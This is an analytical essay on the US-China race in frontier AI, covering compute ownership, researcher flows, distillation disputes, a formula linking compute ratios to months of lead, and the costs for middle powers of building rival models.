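| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD, and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 0.20 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for what Chinese companies own covers only the first row. Its 10% figure for chips that have ended up in China is close to the total of the first three rows. The 14% figure covers all the chips Chinese firms can use, including those they rent in other countries. The same data explain the ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, where the writer Dan Wang gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute, about the ratio of 72% to 10%. If rented chips count as Chinese, the ratio is closer to five.

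These numbers are uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much Chinese firms rent. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models would need for training and use, also came to about 2.8 million, which supports the first but doesn't remove the uncertainty. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on China's computing clusters cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Still, only a very large error would change the ranking, because at ChinaTalk's central estimate all Chinese firms together can use little more than half as much compute as Google owns.

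### Where the researchers come from and where they stay

People are harder to assign to a country than chips. Most studies sample top researchers from those who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and use the country of their first degree as a rough guide to origin. By this measure, American AI depends heavily on people from China. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that researchers of American and Chinese origin made up 75% of the top talent at US institutions, up from 58% in 2019. Those of Chinese origin made up 38% in 2022, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and 35.7% in 2025, according to Qian.

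Most Chinese AI researchers who came to the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of the 100 who were of Chinese origin and worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions six years later. Earlier work by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covered the years up to 2018 and similarly found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

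However, these studies follow people who had already moved, so they don't cover those who never left China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that the share of researchers with Chinese degrees who remained in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. Nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities among researchers at the 2025 conference were Chinese. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University was the most frequent affiliation among that year's authors, with Google second.

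It seems that the United States has kept most of the researchers it attracted, while China has begun to keep more of those it trains. Qian goes too far in calling the flow of talent one-way, from China to the United States, since Qian also names prominent returnees, including the head of Moonshot AI. Conference papers are an imperfect guide to the frontier because they leave out researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

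The number of top researchers in a country may matter less than these comparisons imply. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Yet DeepSeek was just under six months behind the frontier in August 2026. A country doesn't need thousands of elite researchers to have one firm that close to the frontier, though it may need thousands to have several such firms.

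### Hard cases of nationality

Any count by country needs a rule for assigning firms, chips and researchers. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as American, although it started in London and still has its headquarters there. If it counted as British, the United Kingdom would have held the capability record twice in 2025, for 16 days in spring and 23 days in late autumn, and the frontier since 2023 would not have been purely American.

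For most purposes, the laboratory is better classed as American, because Google owns it, supplies its chips and earns the revenue from its models. The British government has authority over the London offices and the people in them, but it could not order Google to keep providing compute. Still, the case shows that a team outside the United States and China can do frontier work when a rich parent company funds it.

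The chips are much less American than the companies that design and buy them. According to Akimitsu's figures, Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, is 8,100 for packaging and about 10,000 for ASML's machines, compared with 490 for model developers.

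China similarly dominates the supply of some raw materials, and produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking. Akimitsu explains that such a position can matter even when the material is cheap, because the supplier can refuse to sell it. China did so in 2024, when it banned gallium exports to the United States. A price rise is a smaller threat, because it raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only about 0.1%.

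The supply chain runs through several countries that have no firm near the frontier. These countries cannot build the leading models with what they make, but a long interruption in supply from Taiwan or the Netherlands would hold back both American and Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions.

American laboratories own the models that their Chinese-born researchers help build, so those models are American for the purposes of sales and regulation. But the researchers' origin casts doubt on the idea that Americans invent and the Chinese copy. If more than a third of the top researchers in the United States took their first degrees in China, a lack of inventive people can hardly explain why Chinese firms trail. Differences in compute, money or working conditions are more plausible reasons.

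Rented compute is the hardest to assign to one country. ChinaTalk's largest category is the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms use abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia. ByteDance, for example, uses a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, together with the American company Oracle. The chips there could be counted as Malaysian because of where they are, Chinese because of who uses them, or American to the extent that Oracle owns them.

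ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use such clusters for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection seems weak because a training run needs fast links among the chips inside the data centre, not between the data centre and the developer's office. If ByteDance trained a frontier model in Johor, the model would count as Chinese, but neither of Epoch AI's figures for China's share of compute would include the chips used to train it.

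## Why firms with less compute can follow but rarely lead

An AI developer can give its model an ability by inventing a method, reproducing one that others have shown to work, or training the model on answers from another model that already has the ability. Developers have built reasoning models in all three ways. OpenAI invented them with o1. DeepSeek then built its own reasoning model, R1, although OpenAI had not published its method. DeepSeek also taught much smaller models to reason by training them on worked answers from R1.

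Reproducing a method and distilling a stronger model are different kinds of copying, but the claim that everyone behind the leaders can only copy does not distinguish between them. Reproduction takes skilled researchers and a lot of trial and error. Distillation takes less of both, as long as the stronger model is available.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether invention, reproduction or distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Some Chinese start-ups are at least that far behind, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer firm more than the richer one. If a new algorithm makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a firm with ten times the compute is still ten times ahead.

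### Inventing better methods

A firm that is short of chips has good reason to look for ways to use less compute. It can also risk trying an untested method, because a failed run costs it far less than it would a firm whose runs are many times larger. Chinese laboratories have found several important ways to save compute, and two of the best known came from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention saves memory by compressing the record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) that a model uses while writing an answer. Uncompressed, this record takes up much of the chip's memory in a long conversation.

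The other invention, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The training algorithm needs to know whether an answer is better or worse than the model's usual standard. Developers had often trained a second network to predict that standard. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group:

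advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the developer no longer has to train and run the second network.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave more examples in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces the computation and memory a model needs for long texts, and Z.ai has adopted it. Moonshot AI has designed a different kind of attention that handles up to a million tokens. It also built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values but use much less memory than the usual formats.

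All this shows that Chinese firms can do more than imitate. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, an essay from a newsletter on Chinese AI, even credits them with leading the world in efficiency research. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American firms can use them too. Some inventions also help firms with more compute the most. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves efficiency more in larger training runs.

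Finding new methods also takes compute, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final training runs, mostly for experiments, while Z.ai spent about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million. OpenAI outspent Z.ai 24 to one and MiniMax 41 to one on this work, compared with 18 to one and 15 to one on final runs, so the Chinese firms were furthest behind in spending on the work that produces new methods.

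American firms can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Qian reports an eightfold difference, and Epoch AI's estimate may be lower because it leaves out senior staff.

The most important inventions have come from companies with a lot of compute. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and reasoning models. Epoch AI accepts that these inventions may not have needed much compute. Reasoning models are a good test because DeepSeek already had one of the tools for building them, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. It published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, but OpenAI was the first to show how far reinforcement learning could take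 a general-purpose model. DeepSeek had ideas of its own, but it may have lacked the compute to try this one at scale, or the confidence that it would work.

Chinese firms have also tended to take their goals from American ones. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. Liang said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation.

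Still, a firm can lead with less compute than its rivals. Anthropic has held the capability record despite having less compute than OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A good team can apparently overcome a modest shortage, but Chinese firms face a larger one.

### Reproducing what others have found

Knowing that a method works saves a laboratory much of the work of finding it. Ideas spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change employers. Sometimes just learning that something is possible leads others to put serious effort into it. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) warned that Chinese companies could also obtain algorithmic secrets and training data through hacking or insiders.

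Developers with less compute can reproduce frontier advances quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, although only a rough outline of the original was public. RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute and scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

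Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that reproducing others' work can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a firm that learned a new model's recipe on release day would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from others has not spared them that expense. Rich laboratories also copy. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement.

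Epoch AI also argues that ideas and researchers move in both directions, so the poorer firm gains little on the richer one. This argument is less convincing, because a firm that is behind has more to learn. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Leading American firms pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Followers can wait for the lower price, which the leader can't do without giving up its lead.

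But the saving shrinks as the follower catches up. Once it reaches the frontier, it has to pay for the newest data and test unproven ideas itself.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

In strict distillation, the student model learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, but an outside firm usually sees only the text the teacher produces. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* distinguishes "white-box" distillation, which requires access to the teacher's inner workings, from "black-box" distillation, which does not. Both are ordinary techniques, and American developers may use them to make smaller versions of their own models.

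Distillation is attractive because reinforcement learning uses so much compute. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail many times before it finds a good solution, and every attempt uses compute. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now devote more than half of their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A student model that trains on good solutions skips much of this search. The article reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

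DeepSeek also distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of various sizes. Epoch AI compares these models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The sizes are in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
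| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The seven-billion-parameter student model kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on AIME and GPQA Diamond. On MATH alone, distillation would appear to lose little performance. The smallest student did badly on GPQA Diamond's science questions, which have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

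This took little data by the standards of the field. The 800,000 examples, at about 5,000 tokens each, come to about four billion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Nathan Lambert, a researcher Epoch AI cites, thinks this amount of data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

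The compute that distillation saves is harder to estimate across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its developers' method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but such votes can hide a large difference on hard tasks, as they do on Arena.

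From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI concludes that distillation could reduce the compute a firm needs by several times, though probably not by ten times. It considers distillation the most promising of the three approaches and the one that clearly favours firms with less compute, since a frontier laboratory has no stronger model to learn from.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, is a poor way to take the lead on its own. The teacher's developer can keep its best model private, and the student may do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. A student can surpass its teacher if its developer adds reinforcement learning, which is easiest in programming, where a computer can check the results. But this extra training brings back the need for compute.

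A firm that focuses on one field can save far more compute than one trying to match a frontier model in everything. This helps explain why Chinese firms sometimes lead in particular areas. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, but at the time it was more than four months behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

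### The accusations and the replies

American accusations began with DeepSeek. Microsoft's security researchers reportedly noticed suspicious data transfers through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the accounts may have been linked to DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of organised collection by Chinese firms. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, report that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

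In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It traced the largest campaign, with 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba. The White House had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 using illicitly obtained data and banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

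Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that China's embassy called the charges about Kimi K3 entirely unfounded. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in talks with the US Commerce Department that July. According to the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Few Chinese researchers see distillation as unethical, since American firms trained their own models on material they took from the internet for free.

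Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic wants the US government to act against its Chinese competitors. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, so their investigation does not depend on American companies' word. They found that firms and universities were using American models to create training data for Qwen and other systems, and that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

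There is good evidence that distillation is widespread in China, but it is much less certain how much the best Chinese models owe to it. A count of messages measures how much a firm collected, but not how much its model improved. Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have learned this from chatbot text on the public internet. Chan told the House committee that distillation should be prevented but does not fully explain Chinese progress, since American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers.

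### How a shortage of compute turns into months

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories lead the Chinese ones by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. It puts the Americans' compute at about 16 times that of the Chinese, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. But the institute estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation closes about half of that gap.

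The result is close to the average seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured. But if distillation explains the whole difference, then better algorithms, reproduced ideas and theft have gained China nothing on balance, which is hard to believe. ChinaTalk suspects that following the Americans saves China more than 6.5 months in total. It also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than measured, because American firms hold back their best models.

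A simple formula shows why saving three quarters of the compute might close only half the gap. It is an illustration, not the institute's own model:

lead in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

R is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is a laboratory's chips multiplied by its efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. If chips grew fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, g would be 15.

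The formula gives the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now. With R at 16 and g at 15, the lead is 12 × 2.77 ÷ 2.71, or about 12 months. If distillation makes the follower's compute go four times as far, R drops to 4, the square root of 16, so the lead halves to about six months. Distillation would have to make the follower's compute go 16 times as far to eliminate the lead.

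The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that both sides' compute grows at the same steady rate, and that each puts the same share of it into its best model. None of this is quite true. The result also depends heavily on which ratio one uses:

| Leader's advantage in effective compute (R) | Lead if g = 10 | Lead if g = 15 | Lead if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.4 months | 12.3 months | 9.8 months |
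| 7 | 10.1 months | 8.6 months | 6.9 months |
| 5 | 8.4 months | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 4 | 7.2 months | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |

The United States as a whole has about seven times as much compute as China, or five times as much if rented chips count as Chinese. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the figure of 16 to the countries, but in ChinaTalk's account it compares laboratories. The difference matters for the argument about distillation because, with a fivefold advantage and g at 15, the formula already gives a lead of seven months, which would leave almost nothing for distillation to explain.

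The compute ratio between laboratories is more relevant to who builds the best model, because chips that choose advertisements for a social network do not train one. Even that ratio may exaggerate the disadvantage of having less compute. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim, a compute specialist then at the think tank RAND, compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, though it cannot make many products or supply a large market. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. They did not do so on Epoch AI's index, but his argument explains how a country with a severe shortage of compute can stay within a few months of the leader.

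With g at 15, each doubling of compute adds only about three months to the lead. A well-run laboratory could make up that gap with a good idea or a well-timed release, which fits Anthropic's record against richer American rivals. Anthropic argues that by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls, the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the formula, a 12-month lead requires a 15-fold advantage in effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires a 225-fold advantage. A lead that long would be more plausible if AI began to speed up AI research.

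### Two explanations for a steady lag

The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this lag better than independent innovation does.

But a lag can stay steady without copying, because the lead in the formula stays the same as long as R and g do. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that the gap in capability has not changed much because the gap in compute probably hasn't either. Both explanations could be partly right, and the steadiness of the lag doesn't show how much each contributes.

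A better test is what happens when distillation becomes harder. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of organised data collection. Anthropic says early evidence points to a drop of 90% to 99% in the data distillers obtain, though it expects them to find ways around the new defences. Coding models also still have to show customers the code they write.

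If Chinese models fell further behind, distillation defences would probably be part of the reason, but the United States tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time, so the two effects will be hard to separate. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, while DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning.

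ByteDance is a cleaner but smaller test. In July 2026, before the new defences, its founder Zhang Yiming told staff that the company would not distil other firms' models. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, he said that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that surpassing the leaders that way would be difficult. Another report attributed the decision to fear of the White House. Zhang acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind, which the company could withstand because it earns money elsewhere.

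## Whether other countries could build frontier models

No country other than the United States and China has a model near the frontier today. The claim that others "cannot" build one may mean that none has one now, that a frontier model would cost more than any of them is willing to pay, or that no amount of money would be enough. Only the last would make the two-country frontier permanent. The debate is mostly about middle powers such as France, Japan, South Korea and Canada.

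### The best models from elsewhere

The French firm Mistral AI launched Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that a preview version scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.

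Three weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that version of the index with version 5, which bases 60% of the score on private tests or hidden answers. Old and new scores are not comparable, so the table uses only version 5. Its figures come from Artificial Analysis, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) and, for the newest model, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

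| Model | Country | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 5 |

The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 25 under the new version, down from 38, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. GLM-5.3 fell from 45 to 32, so it stayed seven points ahead. The finished Large 4 is 32 points behind Opus 5.5 and ten behind Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it is a large advance on Mistral Medium 3.5.

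Mistral's best result is in hacking. Large 4 scored 82% on one test, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Tom's Hardware notes that the two American models declined some of the tasks, and both beat Mistral on the other two cyber tests in the same set. Mistral's lead on the first test is therefore weak evidence of greater skill, although a customer whose request is refused may not care why.

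Other countries are further from the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the main Asian efforts. South Korea supports competing groups of domestic firms, and its science ministry counts eight Korean models among Epoch AI's notable models of 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Notable models are not necessarily near the frontier, and Brookings does not consider the Korean models equal to the best. Japan's Noetra, which has 44 investors, is building models for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips and expects to have a multimodal model around fiscal year 2028.

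The claim that other countries cannot build frontier models is correct if it describes the present. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN built its Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2, so it did not do the most expensive part of the training itself. The Canadian firm Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2026, a sign that smaller developers are merging to survive.

### The case that middle powers are shut out

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers lack the capital, energy, chips and talent to compete, and the revenue to keep going. The lack of revenue makes the other shortages worse, since a newcomer has to pay for several models before it has many customers.

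A newcomer would also have to catch up with a country whose computing capacity is still growing. Today's American lead in models doesn't yet reflect the data centres opening this year, which result from earlier decisions. Leicht observes that even the most ambitious middle-power projects would only match the capacity America had a year ago. He doubts that a new method would get round the problem, because firms with a lot of compute also have an advantage in finding one.

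This is a strong argument that other countries can't take the lead, but a weaker one that they can't get close to it. Chinese laboratories have come close with far less compute, and a rich country could afford what Z.ai, for example, spends on research compute. Leicht replies that following may not remain affordable. If the cost of following stays at a fixed share of the leaders' costs while most revenue goes to the leaders, followers will lose more money with each generation of models.

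Leicht is most worried about a government that spends a few hundred million on a national developer, hears that things are going well, and puts off securing access to American models. The government may then push its own firms and offices to use the inferior domestic product. He wants middle powers to negotiate long-term import agreements instead. These should let customers switch developers if prices rise, and spread the supply over data centres in several countries in case chips run short. In case access is cut off completely, he recommends secure domestic computing for defence and a fallback developer such as Mistral.

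### Sharing the cost

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) agrees that no middle power can keep up alone, but argues that a group of them could. Developing a model costs the same however many countries use it, although the cost of running it rises with the number of users. If ten countries split the development cost equally, each would pay a tenth of it and get the model.

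The group, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, projects costs by extending past growth rates:

leading training run in 2028 = $0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

leading compute cluster in 2028 = $3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion

Several rich countries could easily pay this between them. But as the authors acknowledge, it covers only one run and one cluster, and a developer needs much more than that. The authors expect that keeping up as the frontier advances would take significantly more investment than the capacity now planned.

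Some of that capacity is also late. The plan relied on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender on 30 July 2026 and that the first sites should start operating around mid-2028. The Commission had hoped for €20 billion, but the tender offers up to €10 billion in public money and leaves the rest to private investors.

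The blueprint's best-known figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 names from Google Scholar's list for machine learning. Because either condition is enough, a researcher who left India decades ago and works at Google counts, whether or not India would join the partnership. Citation counts also measure the influence of published papers, some of them old, while much of the knowledge in frontier laboratories is unpublished. The figure shows that plenty of able people have ties to other countries, but not how many of them would move.

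### What an attempt at parity would cost

In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The episode led Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, to work out what a serious attempt to build a frontier model outside the US and China would require. He estimated the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

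| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About three million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI firms | $25 billion |
| Government supercomputers and rented chips for the first months | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
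| Access to foreign AI agents that write code | $3 billion |
| Sum | $486–511 billion |

Leicht claims only that his estimate is of the right order of magnitude. Some items look too high. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives ($5 million to $8 million a year) they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would hardly change the total, since more than half of it is for chips and data centres.

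The total comes to $125 billion a year, about three times Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That seems high for a project that would serve few customers at first, but Anthropic's spending is growing fast, and a newcomer would have to pay extra for chips, builders and staff. Even if the true cost were half that, it would far exceed current plans. Europe hopes to raise €30 billion (about $35 billion) in public and private money for its gigafactory programme.

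The obstacle is therefore the price, and whether governments would pay it, more than technical impossibility. Leicht concludes that in practice they won't. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because they would accept a partnership that followed the frontier closely rather than reached it. They would also bet on new methods instead of matching American spending. Leicht considers such bets unlikely to succeed and estimates the cost of the only approach known to work.

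### Time and political unity

Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch, if all went well. Europe has sometimes built quickly in an emergency, and he points out that Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months in 2022. But the gigafactories will have taken more than three years from announcement to operation, and they are far smaller than what he proposes. A coalition would also have to aim for where the frontier will be when the project is finished.

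Keeping the coalition together might be harder than paying for it. Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they depend heavily on American security guarantees. Washington could offer any member data centres or an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He therefore proposes that members commit most of their money and staff in advance, with no right to withdraw them.

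The United States could also refuse to sell the chips. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold goods that American chipmakers need, such as the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a blog post by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, doubts that such threats would work, because a country can use them only if it can withstand American retaliation, including in unrelated fields. Brookings advises against making the threats. Unless the coalition solves this problem, $500 billion might not buy a frontier model, because the coalition has no comparable source of chips.

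European joint technology projects have had mixed results. Airbus, which operates across several countries, became a world-class aircraft maker. Brookings attributes its success to having its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers who had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud infrastructure, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. In AI, European governments still argue over which country will host the computers and whose national firm will lead, which looks more like Gaia-X than Airbus.

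### The lesson of South Korean steel

*Against Comparative Advantage* makes a different case for building models, using the example of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel because the country had no iron ore, little domestic demand and a very efficient competitor in Japan. South Korea went ahead anyway. By 1981 the Bank was calling its steelmaker, POSCO, the most efficient in the world, and by 1985 POSCO had lower costs than its Japanese rival, Nippon Steel.

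The example is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a country's present strengths as fixed. But POSCO took more than a decade to earn that reputation, and we can't infer from one success chosen in hindsight how often such bets succeed. A steel mill can also find buyers for an ordinary product if it makes it cheaply, whereas Leicht expects most AI revenue to go to whoever has the best model.

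The post proposes that middle powers keep buying American models instead of competing at the frontier. They would maintain state-backed laboratories as a fallback, with Japanese-style support from domestic companies. A decent alternative at home would also strengthen their position when they negotiate access.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that a fallback would not solve the problem that would justify a national project. If the United States withholds its best models, followers can neither distil them nor see what they are trying to reproduce, and second-best models won't protect anyone. If access stays open, importing is cheaper. This argument leaves out partial or temporary restrictions, as happened in June. A fallback could keep hospitals and government offices running for some weeks even if it could not compete with the best model. Leicht himself recommended a fallback in *Import Imperatives*.

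### Whether open-weight models are enough

Many countries may not need a frontier model of their own. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that the competition is two contests. The United States and China are fighting for the lead, while other states need only AI that is good enough for their purposes, which they can get without developing frontier models. Open-weight models make this possible by repeatedly catching up with the frontier within months. Chatham House, a British think tank, also separates the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI and find uses for it. It thinks a fall in AI investment could shift attention to cheaper open models and help smaller countries.

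Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index suggests that how well open-weight models compare with the leading closed models depends on the task. On a test of whether maintainers of real software projects would accept a model's changes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, slightly above Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on another programming test. But it scored 37% on very hard expert questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. An open-weight model may therefore be enough for a software firm, but a research institute using the same model would give up a lot of performance.

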